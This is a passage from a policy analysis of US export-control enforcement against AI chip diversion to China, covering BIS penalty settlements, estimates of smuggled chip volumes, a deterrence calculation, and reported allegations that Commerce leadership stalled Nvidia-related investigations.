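BIS also brought more serious charges than it did against Applied. It based 57 of the 61 counts on acting with knowledge, while Crowell & Moring's *Joint Criminal and Civil Export Controls Enforcement* notes that BIS more often uses the offense that doesn't require proof of knowledge.

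The civil penalty was $95.3 million. BIS agreed to credit half of it once Cadence paid the criminal penalty of nearly $118 million (a $72 million fine and $45 million in forfeiture). The Justice Department took 20% off the maximum fine for partial cooperation and also credited Cadence for payments to BIS. After both credits, the total was more than $140 million, roughly three times the value of the goods. BIS required two audits but did not impose a denial order, not even a suspended one.

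### The four settlements compared

| Company | Item | Buyer | Transaction value | BIS penalty | Self-disclosure | Criminal plea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seagate (April 2023) | Hard disk drives | Huawei | $1.1 billion | $300 million (27% of value) | None mentioned by BIS | None announced |
| Cadence (July 2025) | Chip-design hardware, software and technology | National University of Defense Technology | $45.3 million | $95.3 million (210%) | None to the Justice Department | Guilty plea to conspiracy |
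| Exyte (January 2026) | Flowmeters, pressure transmitters and other factory parts | SMIC's Beijing subsidiary | $2.85 million | $1.5 million (53%) | Yes | None announced |
| Applied Materials (February 2026) | Ion implanting equipment | SMIC and its subsidiaries | $126.3 million | $252.5 million (200%) | None mentioned in the settlement | None; Justice Department closed its inquiry |

Cadence's percentage is above 200% partly because the $45.3 million excludes five of the violations. The fixed maximum can also exceed twice the value of a small sale.

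Seagate paid a far smaller share than the two large companies that settled later. BIS revised its penalty guidelines in September 2024, between Seagate's settlement and the later ones, and its current leadership has stressed tougher fines. The goods also differed, since chip factory equipment is more sensitive than hard drives. Four cases are too few to tell how much each of these factors mattered, but a company negotiating now would be unwise to expect Seagate's terms.

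### The inquiry into TSMC

A case involving TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, could produce a larger fine than any of these. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor, the Ascend 910B, and found a piece of silicon that TSMC had made. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the part. That November the Commerce Department sent another "is informed" letter, ordering TSMC to stop shipping to China any chips of that generation or newer that could be used for AI.

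In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more (Claims Journal, 2025). Under the doubling rule, a fine that large would require about $500 million in transactions. It was unclear at the time how or when the matter would end (Cao, 2025). BIS cannot have imposed a fine of that size by February 2026, when it ranked Applied's $252 million penalty as its second-highest.

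The legal question would be what TSMC knew or should have noticed about its customer. If Sophgo was a front for Huawei, TSMC was in a similar position to the manufacturer selling a server to the reseller in Kuala Lumpur. But it had much more technical information, because a contract chipmaker receives the chip's design.

### Whether corporate fines deter

BIS presents these penalties as warnings to other exporters. Peters, its enforcement chief, cited the Cadence, Exyte and Applied fines in a February 2026 speech, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* (2026). McBride and Dibble also see Applied's fine, set at twice the transaction value, as an attempt to make fines more than a cost of doing business.

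Applied's $252.5 million penalty was about 1% of its $25.8 billion in revenue for fiscal year 2022. Profit on the sales is a better comparison than total revenue, because a company deciding whether to make a sale weighs the fine against what that sale will earn. If Applied had a 30% profit margin on the implanters, it earned about $38 million and paid more than six times that.

Deterrence also depends on the chance of being caught. Seagate's fine was roughly twice its profit, so a company expecting the same terms would profit on average from a violation if its chance of being caught was below about 50%. If Seagate had expected to pay the $2.2 billion maximum, that threshold would have been about 7%. On this measure, BIS's recent penalties should deter much more strongly than Seagate's did.

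The strongest evidence on the other side is Applied's own estimate that it could lose more than $1 billion a year if SMIC took all its business elsewhere. A supplier with that much at stake could tolerate a $252.5 million fine even if it were certain to be fined, because the law bases the maximum penalty on the value of the illegal shipments rather than the value of the customer relationship they preserve.

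Applied and Exyte do not seem to have made this kind of calculation, because both believed they were acting legally. A large fine is useful against such companies mainly if it persuades them to check their interpretation with BIS first. Applied filed more than 100 license applications for SMIC between 2020 and 2022, but nothing in the order suggests that it asked BIS whether its theory was right. Fines work less well for this purpose if companies cannot easily get advice. CSIS found in September 2026 that government training and outreach had slowed as penalties rose, and *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026) likewise describes a Commerce Department that engages less with industry. Training would probably have done more than a higher maximum fine to help Exyte's staff in China comply.

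Deterrence is also weaker when the punishment comes late or falls on people who didn't commit the violation. The last conduct charged in Applied's case took place in July 2022, three and a half years before the settlement. Shareholders bear a corporate fine, while the managers who approved the sales may have collected their bonuses and left. The Justice Department's announcement of the Cadence plea named no individual defendants.

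### The threat of a denial order

None of these companies lost its export privileges. Seagate and Applied received suspended denial orders, and Cadence and Exyte received none.

BIS has good reasons to avoid imposing a full denial order on a company like Applied. About 90% of Applied's revenue came from outside the United States during the period of the violations, and the order would have stopped it from exporting from Gloucester to any customer. Chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea that supply American companies would have struggled to get machines and spare parts. Foreign competitors would have gained the business, and SMIC might have been able to buy from them. By contrast, most of the immediate damage from BIS's 2018 denial order against ZTE fell on ZTE itself, a Chinese company, though its American suppliers also lost sales.

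But Applied's managers can make the same assessment. A threat is not very credible if carrying it out would seriously harm US industry, and large suppliers may come to regard a suspended order as a formality. The order still gives them a strong reason to pay on time and finish their audits, because missing a deadline would force BIS to decide publicly whether to act.

BIS could make the threat more believable by narrowing it, for example to a three-year ban on selling one type of equipment to China. Chip factories elsewhere would keep their supplier, and the company would lose the kind of business that had tempted it to break the rules. The ban would do less good if a foreign competitor took over the sales, as Applied feared would happen at SMIC.

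### Legal theories no court has tested

A settlement ends the dispute without a judge ruling on the legal question. Applied gave up its right to challenge the order in court, so BIS's view of equipment finished abroad remains the agency's interpretation, which another company could still contest.

The law firm ArentFox Schiff writes that the settlement "raises significant questions" about goods assembled abroad with American parts, and Wiggin and Dana, another firm, concludes that manufacturers must now consider whether such goods are sufficiently "foreign". BIS relied on several facts together: production had started in Massachusetts, nearly every part came from there, and the process served a single restricted customer. The order gives little guidance on whether BIS would treat the finished machines as American if a company instead sent half-built machines to South Korea for many customers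 and bought a third of the parts from Korean suppliers. The question matters less for advanced AI chips, because the foreign direct product rule can cover them even when they are made entirely abroad.

A company that settles has not necessarily accepted BIS's reasoning. Supply Chain Dive quoted Applied as saying a resolution was in the best interest of the company and its customers, employees and shareholders. Seagate's chief executive gave a similar explanation and added that the company had believed it was complying. Even a company with a good legal argument may prefer a known fine to years of litigation against the agency that decides its license applications.

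### Why smugglers rarely settle

All four companies had compliance staff, years of archived email and enough money to pay a penalty. BIS could reconstruct Applied's decisions almost day by day because Applied's employees had written them down and the company had kept the records. A shell company like Hao Global has few such staff or records and little money, and a suspended denial order does not deter a business created for a few transactions. Against such companies, investigators have to rely on arrests, seizures and forfeiture.

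The violations in these settlements are also old. The latest, Applied's second attempted shipment, was in July 2022, three months before BIS introduced the first controls on advanced AI chips. All the cases concerned restricted customers rather than the performance limits that now determine which AI chips need a license. BIS could still settle with a server manufacturer or chip distributor over sales made since those controls began, but the five-year statute of limitations on the earliest sales expires in October 2027.

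## Enforcement totals compared with estimates of smuggled chips

BIS's enforcement totals rose sharply in 2025. The table shows its figures for calendar years, from BIS's annual report to Congress.

| Measure | Calendar 2024 | Calendar 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civil penalties | $10 million | $108 million |
| Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution | $6 million | $216 million |
| Indictments | 112 | 162 |

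BIS reported that in fiscal year 2025, which ended on September 30, its investigations led to the convictions of 65 people and companies, with prison terms totaling 2,668 months. It also sent 455 warning letters and made 705 detentions and 232 seizures.

Peters has used the fiscal-year figures to argue that enforcement brings in more than it costs. Export Enforcement received $87 million that year and generated $192 million in penalties, more than $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution, according to Free Press Journal. But two investigations, of Cadence and a helicopter company, produced most of that total of about $279 million. The rest came to $30 million, roughly a third of the budget.

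### The civil penalties

Cadence's $95.3 million penalty made up 88% of the civil penalties BIS imposed in fiscal year 2025. BIS would collect less than the total it imposed because it credited Cadence's criminal payment against the company's civil penalty.

A single case also made up most of the previous year's penalties. BIS's review of its 2024 enforcement lists a $5.8 million penalty against TE Connectivity, an electronics manufacturer, for sending low-level items to parties tied to Chinese military electronics programs. Without the largest case in each calendar year, civil penalties still roughly tripled, from about $4 million to about $13 million, but these amounts are so small that one more settlement could change the comparison.

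Penalty totals are just as erratic over longer periods. Seagate alone agreed to pay $300 million in 2023, thirty times the total for 2024. The Applied Materials penalty will make the 2026 total more than double the 2025 total. These swings mostly reflect when large cases settled.

BIS also counted 53 "administrative enforcement actions" in fiscal year 2025, but only 11 were settlements. Another 29 were denial orders that followed criminal convictions, mostly for smuggling guns or ammunition, and 13 were temporary denial orders, mostly against Russian airlines.

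Ten of the settlements included a fine, and three of those involved companies in the chip industry: Cadence, GlobalFoundries, and Alpha and Omega Semiconductor. GlobalFoundries, a contract chipmaker, paid $500,000 for sending $17.1 million of wafers to a Chinese company on the Entity List. Alpha and Omega Semiconductor paid $4.25 million over about 1,650 items destined for Huawei, mainly power controllers. None of the ten fines concerned advanced AI chips.

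### Few chip cases among the convictions

The annual report describes 63 of the 65 convictions and leaves out the other two because courts sealed them. Twenty-eight of the 63 concern firearms, gun parts or ammunition, and the defendants in those cases received nearly half of all the prison time. Other cases involve drug trafficking, stolen military equipment and unregistered pesticides.

Only two of the 63 convictions clearly concern chip technology. Lin Chen received four months in prison for exporting chipmaking equipment to a Chinese company on the Entity List. BIS lists Cadence's criminal fine as $78.5 million, about 93% of the year's criminal fines. A broader definition would add some cases about electronic components for Russia, but none of the 63 convictions involves AI chips.

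The average sentence across all 65 convictions was 41 months, ten times what Chen received. This average is a poor measure of how chip smuggling is punished because it includes John Walker, whose crimes included aircraft fraud and employing uncertified mechanics. Walker received 405 months and accounts for $70.2 million of the $81.5 million in forfeitures.

AI chip cases are absent partly because of timing. BIS counts convictions by the date of sentencing, and Hsu pleaded guilty in October 2025, just after the fiscal year ended. Most of the other AI chip prosecutions began later, so their results can only appear in later years' totals.

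BIS does not break down its 162 indictments by type of goods. *Episode 389 — Review of 2025 Trade Enforcement*, a trade lawyer's review for the legal news site JD Supra, found that criminal enforcement was slower in 2025 than in 2024 and attributed this to the change of administration. The BIS total and the review probably cover different cases, since BIS includes gun smuggling and other crimes that a trade lawyer might leave out.

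Detentions and seizures are more relevant measures because they can keep goods out of China. But BIS does not publish their value or the goods involved, so one seizure could be a parcel of rifle parts or a warehouse full of chips.

### The first estimate of the smuggled volume

BIS's annual report does not estimate how many AI chips smugglers have moved to China, but outside researchers have made estimates. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, published an early one in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). It put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000.

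The researchers started from six news outlets' reports of large-scale smuggling, then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation thousands of times with different values for each uncertain input. They modeled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small quantities from resellers and send them on to China. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, buy large quantities directly from manufacturers, and divert a share.

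The researchers separately searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The advertised stock implied about 100,000 H100s. CNAS warned that these data were "patchy and likely unreliable", and different sellers may have advertised the same chips, or chips they did not have.

The weakest part of the model is its estimate of how many front companies there are and how much each one buys. News reports can show that some exist, but the ones reporters have found may be unusually large or careless.

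### Newer estimates

Later researchers often count "H100-equivalents" instead of chips because newer chips are more powerful. The conversion divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. It ignores differences in memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is.

The most detailed estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. It estimates that smugglers moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

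Epoch made the estimate in two ways. For the first, it listed diversions alleged in indictments and news investigations, totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted the total down for false or exaggerated allegations and up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000.

For its second method, Epoch multiplied the number of vendors selling smuggled chips in China by the number of chips each sold in a year. For 2024, it assumed 38 to 150 vendors, and generally between 204 and 12,000 chips per vendor. It then added chips that reach users without going through a vendor. The median estimate was about 700,000 chips. Epoch combined the results of the two methods, giving more weight to the first.

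The two medians are fairly close, which is encouraging, but the methods are not fully independent because some of the same chips may appear in both sets of evidence. The weakest assumption is the detection rate. Epoch used a median of about 25%, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be easier or harder to detect than chip smuggling. For the same amount detected, lowering the rate from 80% to 10% multiplies the estimated total by eight.

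Supermicro and Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, also make up almost 90% of Epoch's list of alleged diversions. Epoch treated them as separate cases in April 2026, eight months before prosecutors linked Megaspeed to the Supermicro case. If some chips were counted in both cases, the total would be lower.

The table shows median estimates by year, with 90% ranges in parentheses. The ChinaTalk projection for 2025 is based on the CNAS figure for 2024, so it does not independently confirm that figure.

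| Estimate | Year | Chips | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

Trade statistics provide evidence about smuggling that does not depend on journalists or prosecutors. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China. Smugglers have reason to hide the destination from Malaysian officials but less reason to hide the goods from Chinese officials, because China does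 not prohibit the sale of chips that the United States restricts.

At $281,000 for an eight-chip server, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 91,000 chips. This estimate's main weakness is that it assumes the missing exports were restricted servers. Countries can classify the same goods differently, and a shipment that passes through Hong Kong may appear under different countries in the two sets of records. The method also leaves out smuggling through other countries.

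C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, counted only chips it could find in documents. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found 56 chips that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought in about six months. C4ADS said its findings almost certainly understated the true volume. The count is useful evidence that restricted chips reach identifiable buyers, but not a useful estimate of the total.

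Two figures from late 2026 are much higher. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites a news report that Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips worth at least $7.5 billion. That would be about half of Epoch's median chip count. The claim comes from two unnamed people who know her, and it is unclear how many of the chips are also among Megaspeed's purchases.

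*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published on December 4 by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, stated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. If an eight-chip H100 server draws 10 kilowatts, that much power could run about 1.2 million H100s. The number would be lower if many of the chips were newer models, which draw more power. SemiAnalysis relied on its own data and published the article for paying subscribers, so outsiders cannot easily check the figure. The figure may also cover most of 2026, unlike Epoch's estimate.

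Other publications repeat these estimates, which can make the evidence look stronger than it is. For example, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites "one estimate" of more than 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025, close to Epoch's median of 466,000. It compares their computing power to that of one or two of the largest AI supercomputers in early 2026.

### What Nvidia disputes

In May 2025 Nvidia dismissed stories of smuggled chips as "tall tales", and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion. He later conceded under oath before Congress that smugglers had taken some Nvidia chips to China, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said Huang had dropped his argument that smuggling was "fake news". Huang's admission does not establish how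 many chips were smuggled.

The smuggling allegation against Megaspeed has a large effect on the estimates, but Megaspeed denies it and Nvidia still disputes it. Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000. Grunewald writes that Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, but did not say how many each warehouse held. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

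Epoch allowed for this uncertainty by assuming that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips had gone to China. If Nvidia is right, Epoch's estimate should be lower, but smuggling by others would still add up to a substantial number of chips.

US officials have been more critical of Nvidia than of the estimates. Dent (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* that officials had pointed to gaps in the company's checks on its customers. Officials' own figures also differ. BIS says the Supermicro defendants conspired to export $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, while the Justice Department's figure of $510 million covers only a few weeks.

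### Prosecuted chips as a share of the total

A rough comparison with Epoch's estimate suggests that US prosecutions cover a minority of the smuggled chips. The Supermicro case accounts for most of the prosecuted total. Prosecutors allege that most of the $2.5 billion worth of servers in that case went on to China, so Epoch counted $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion. The Department of Justice alleges more than $300 million in the Earthmade case. The Hao Global, ALX Solutions and Janford Realtor cases add roughly $110 million, counting only chips that may have reached China. Together, the cases cover about $1.7 billion to $2.9 billion.

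Epoch's median estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips would have cost about $14.6 billion at $31,250 each, the average price implied by its figures for Supermicro. The prosecutions would then cover between 11% and 20% of that amount. Across Epoch's full range of chip estimates, the share could be from about 5% to 44%.

This calculation is partly circular, because Epoch obtained one of its two estimates by assuming what share of smuggling had come to light. Most of the charges are also still allegations. The result therefore does not measure BIS's success rate.

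Naming chips in an indictment is also much easier than intercepting them, because once agents identify a smuggler, they can trace shipments that arrived in China years earlier. In one of the largest known interceptions, agents seized chips worth about $30 million from the New Jersey warehouse, or 0.2% of the estimated flow of smuggled chips.

### When smuggling pays

Enforcement deters a smuggler who cares only about money if

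chance of punishment × cost of punishment > profit.

CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, more than Export Enforcement's $86 million budget for fiscal year 2024. In two cases on Epoch's list, brokers resold chips for about 28% and 106% more than the original price.

Suppose a smuggler in California buys servers for $3 million and sends them to Shenzhen. The inputs in the table are all assumptions, chosen to be plausible rather than taken from a particular case.

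| Assumption | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Resale price in China | $4.5 million |
| Payments to brokers and shippers | $0.5 million |
| Chance that someone detects the shipment | 25% |
| Chance that detection leads to punishment | 50% |
| Proceeds that the smuggler forfeits if punished | $4.5 million |
| Prison sentence | 3 years |
| What the smuggler would pay to avoid a year in prison | $0.5 million |

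The profit is $4.5 million − $3 million − $0.5 million = $1 million. Punishment costs the smuggler $4.5 million in forfeited money and the equivalent of $1.5 million in prison time, or $6 million altogether. The chance of punishment is 25% × 50% = 12.5%, so

expected cost = 12.5% × $6 million = $750,000.

The smuggler comes out $250,000 ahead on average. Deterrence would require a chance of punishment above 1/6, or about 17%.

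In this example, more convictions would raise the expected cost of smuggling more than longer sentences would. Doubling the prison sentence to six years would raise the expected cost to about $940,000, which is still less than the profit. Punishing three quarters of detected smugglers instead of half would raise it to $1.125 million, enough to make the shipment unprofitable. Epoch counts discovery by journalists as detection, but such discoveries may never lead to a conviction.

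Forfeiture matters even more. If the smuggler has moved the money to Hong Kong and US officials cannot recover it, the only penalty is the prison time, valued at $1.5 million. The chance of punishment would then have to exceed 67% to deter the smuggler. An organizer who stays abroad, where US officials cannot make an arrest, may risk very little.

The risk of punishment grows with each shipment. If each one carries an independent 12.5% chance of punishment, someone who makes ten shipments has a 74% chance of being punished at least once. The government can then bring charges over the earlier shipments too, and seek forfeiture of the proceeds. Enforcement is therefore a greater threat to large, long-running networks than to someone who smuggles a single load and stops.

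Smugglers do not know their chance of being punished, and some probably underestimate it. A well-publicized arrest can deter others by making punishment seem more likely, even if the actual chance stays the same.

### Why more cases do not prove that smuggling fell

The number of indictments depends on both how much smuggling occurs and how much of it investigators catch. Suppose 500 smuggling schemes operate in a year and prosecutors charge 10% of them, and so bring 50 cases. If they bring 75 cases the next year, they may have charged 15% of 500 schemes or 10% of 750. BIS would report the same increase whether enforcement had improved or smuggling had grown.

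Fines have the same problem, and they lag further behind the conduct they punish. The 2026 penalty against Applied Materials was for conduct that ended in 2022, so it cannot show what smugglers are doing now. A fall in fines could mean that companies are obeying the rules or that investigators are missing more violations. The totals also leave out some successes, such as a sale that a manufacturer refuses after asking BIS for advice. BIS answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries from exporters in fiscal year 2025, about 15% more than the year before, even though CSIS found that government training and outreach had slowed.

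Available estimates suggest that smuggling grew while penalties were rising. Epoch's median estimate rose from 169,000 smuggled chips in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, and their combined computing power tripled. The ranges for the two years overlap so much that the increase is uncertain. A real increase would not show that enforcement failed, because the ban on H20 sales in April 2025 increased demand for smuggled chips, and smuggling might have grown faster without arrests and seizures.

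A decline in smuggling in 2026 would also be hard to interpret. Epoch AI notes that investigators have disrupted several large smuggling operations, but also that the United States has loosened some controls. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the new policy, so legal sales can have replaced only part of the smuggling so far. Renting chips abroad is a larger alternative, so a Chinese company that stops buying smuggled chips may have started renting instead. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

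Chip prices inside China could help distinguish between these explanations. If enforcement were making smuggling harder, resale prices should rise relative to official prices, and vendors should have fewer chips to sell. If relative prices rose while vendors had more chips to sell, growing demand would be the more likely cause. If relative prices and the number of chips for sale both fell, buyers had probably found another source of computing power.

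## Allegations that Commerce leadership held back investigations

Enforcement totals leave out cases that agents opened but never finished. In November and December 2026, current and former officials told reporters that these included dozens of investigations into Nvidia chips. They blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and senior officials under him, including Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. Lutnick's spokesperson denies the allegation.

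### What CBS News reported

On November 16, CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* quoted former officials who described "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Lutnick. They alleged that the department had failed to act on evidence of smuggling.

On December 3, CBS News reported a more serious accusation in *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*. Investigators reportedly grew so frustrated with interference in 2025 that they began taking cases to the FBI. Dozens of inquiries into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China "ground virtually to a halt", according to the passages quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026).

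Repocharts' *Lutnick Reportedly Blocked Nvidia Chip Smuggling Probes at Commerce* (2026) lists the most specific allegations:

- Lutnick and Kessler held up inquiries into foreign companies suspected of reselling chips to China.
- Some cases that agents had already opened simply went away.
- Officials "macheted down" 50 or 60 investigations after meetings with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and its general counsel, Tim Teter.
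- Officials discouraged inquiries into Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company.
- Agents passed leads directly to the FBI, some of them involving billions of dollars' worth of chips.

The article on Repocharts, a software site, cites The New Republic's account of the CBS report. Its third-hand details deserve less weight than the passages Political Wire quotes word for word.

The sources are current and former Commerce personnel, and those quoted are anonymous. It is unclear how many there are, or whether several were describing the same cases. Neither Political Wire nor Repocharts mentions a case file or a written order to stop work. People inside an enforcement office are well placed to notice that cases have stopped moving, but they may not know why. An agent who hears only that a case is closed could think a supervisor was doing Nvidia a favor when the supervisor actually doubted the evidence.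 Former officials may also resent a leadership that pushed some of them out.

### The Megaspeed email

The best-documented episode concerns Megaspeed. The New York Times reported it on November 9, in an article that Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes at length. Commerce investigators had spent months examining whether the company was smuggling Nvidia chips to China when Teter emailed them in late 2025 to ask about the inquiry. Agents often talk to a company's lawyers, but Teter wrote that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact the investigators.

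The agents were alarmed that Nvidia had invoked their superior's name. Some thought Kessler's dealings with the company violated government procedure and could taint the case. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that officials quickly transferred the case to the Justice Department to protect it. The Justice Department is now criminally investigating Megaspeed.

This account is easier to check than the claim about 50 or 60 investigations, because it involves an email that Congress can ask to see. It also shows that a case can end at Commerce and continue elsewhere. The Times did not establish what Kessler had discussed with Nvidia, and some officials thought he might have created the problem by accident. He could, for example, have told Teter to take a routine question to the agents without considering how it would look.

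Teter had many reasons to call Commerce. CBS News reported in *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* that he led Nvidia's campaign to sell more chips to China and spoke with government officials, including Lutnick, several times a day. A company may lawfully lobby the agency that decides its license applications, but the calls would be improper if officials used them to disclose an investigation of one of Nvidia's customers or to discuss limiting it.

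### The replies

Lutnick's spokesperson called the allegations of interference "completely false" (Raw Story, *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge*, 2026). A White House official said President Trump "maintains complete confidence in the secretary" (Mollman, *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony*, 2026). Neither reply addresses individual cases, but that is weak evidence against Lutnick because officials normally refuse to discuss open investigations.

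Mollenkamp reports in *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* that Lutnick asked a House subcommittee in April 2026 for money to hire more BIS agents and said they would pay for themselves through fines. This also counts in his defense, since someone who wanted weak enforcement in general would have little reason to ask. The request is weaker evidence about whether he protected one company.

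BIS has defended its record by pointing to its 2025 penalties and recent hiring. Nvidia says it did not knowingly sell advanced chips to any company that diverted them to China. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, promised senators that Nvidia would "get to the bottom of" the matter, according to CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*.

Attorney General Todd Blanche told NBC that the Justice Department is not investigating Lutnick, EconoTimes' *Blanche Denies Justice Department Probe Into Lutnick Over Nvidia Export Controls* (2026) reported on December 6. Blanche's statement does not settle whether Lutnick slowed any cases, since an official can mismanage or improperly influence an investigation without committing a crime. Nvidia has received subpoenas in criminal smuggling cases, but prosecutors are treating it as a witness, not the focus, according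 to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

### Who controls a BIS case

No single official decides everything that happens to an export control case. The table shows who normally makes each decision.

| Decision | Who normally makes it |
| --- | --- |
| Open or close an investigation | Special agents and their supervisors in the Office of Export Enforcement |
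| Begin a civil case with a charging letter | The director of that office, working with Commerce Department lawyers |
| Approve a settlement or issue a temporary denial order | The Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement |
| Make the final decision after a hearing | The Under Secretary who heads BIS, now Kessler |
| Add a company to the Entity List | A committee of several departments, chaired by Commerce |
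| Bring criminal charges | The Justice Department |

The EAR do not require Kessler or Lutnick to approve an investigation before agents open it. But every Commerce official in the table works under the two men, who control staff, money and priorities. They can stall a case without closing it, for example by asking for another review or moving its agents to other work. Some of this is legitimate management, because with more than 20 cases per agent, somebody has to decide which ones to drop.

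The FBI does not need BIS's permission to investigate smuggling, conspiracy or false statements, and prosecutors can charge a violation of ECRA without a referral from BIS. Moving a case to the Justice Department also offers some protection from pressure, because once a grand jury is hearing evidence, secrecy rules limit what a BIS agent may tell superiors who are not working on the case.

Prosecutors still depend on BIS in practice. They usually ask its specialists to certify that the goods needed a license and that nobody had obtained one. The FBI also cannot impose a civil fine under the EAR, issue a denial order or put a company on the Entity List. If BIS's leaders were determined to protect a company suspected of smuggling, a criminal case could still go ahead, but the company might keep buying American chips in the meantime.

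The Washington Examiner reported on November 13 that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had made a similar complaint. He said his department had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, but Commerce "has the pen". Commerce chairs the committee that decides on listings and publishes its decisions, so it can hold up a listing that other departments want.

### Staff losses and the 2025 shutdown

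BIS was functioning poorly in 2025 for reasons unrelated to any particular case. A report carried by Marine Link that summer cited two sources who described the bureau as nearly paralyzed. BIS had pushed out experts, lost others through buyouts and resignations, and failed to issue expected rules. The delays also affected Nvidia, which said on July 14 that the government had assured it that licenses for its H20 chip would come. BIS had not issued any by the time of the report. If Nvidia's lawyers had as much influence over Commerce as the CBS sources suggest, that influence did not get the licenses issued quickly.

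The problems continued into 2026. TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* described licensing bottlenecks, departing staff and a lack of policy direction. BIS had also taken on more work, including investigations into whole industries.

Staff losses could plausibly explain slow licensing, but they explain a halt confined to Nvidia cases less well. BIS completed over a quarter more end-use checks in fiscal year 2025 than the year before, and indictments from its investigations also rose. A general staff shortage should have slowed this work too. Staff losses could still have delayed chip cases in particular if the few specialists who understood them were among those who left.

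The government shutdown lasted from October 1 to November 12, 2025. Criminal investigators generally keep working during a shutdown, but many of the lawyers and analysts who support them do not. The shutdown could account for six weeks of the delay in late 2025, but not for cases that had stopped earlier in the year.

Export cases generally take four to five years to investigate and close, so a case that agents opened in early 2025 would normally still be open in December 2026. The CBS sources, however, alleged that work on the cases stopped. To tell a stopped case from a slow one, an auditor would have to look at what agents did each month, such as issuing subpoenas or interviewing witnesses.

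### Trade talks with China

The Trump administration has eased several measures against China while negotiating over tariffs and rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. In a July 2025 letter, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) asked why the government was removing controls on a chip it had restricted three months earlier. The letter cited a Reuters report that renewed Nvidia sales to China were part of the rare-earth talks.

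BIS also suspended the Affiliates Rule during the negotiations and left the Entity List unchanged for the first half of 2026. Outside chip controls, the department withdrew a plan to restrict Chinese drones and shelved another on trucks, according to iTiger's *Senators question why US agency pushed out officials working on Chinese threats*. The senators complained that inquiries into other Chinese technology had stalled under Lutnick.

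This is good evidence that diplomacy affected rules and listings, which are public acts that Beijing can object to. It is only indirect evidence about investigations, which are secret until somebody brings charges. No published account identifies a case that officials stopped because of the talks. Prosecutors also announced Operation Gatekeeper during the talks, hours before Trump approved H200 sales to China. Senators criticized that sequence in a letter to Lutnick published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025).

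Trade policy is an especially poor explanation for the delay in acting against Megaspeed, because Bessent, who has led the negotiations with China, was the one asking for the listing. Raw Story's *'Total breakdown'* (2026) reports that Lutnick also failed to act on Trump's repeated orders to stop chips reaching China through Southeast Asia. If both reports are right, Commerce was more cautious than the officials responsible for the talks. However, Bessent has an interest in blaming Commerce, because doing so clears his own department.

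### How enforcement could grow while chip cases stalled

BIS's claim that enforcement became much stronger in 2025 does not contradict the CBS report. A rough calculation shows why. BIS had about 150 criminal investigators and reported an average of 23 cases per field agent, so it could have had as many as

150 × 23 = 3,450 cases.

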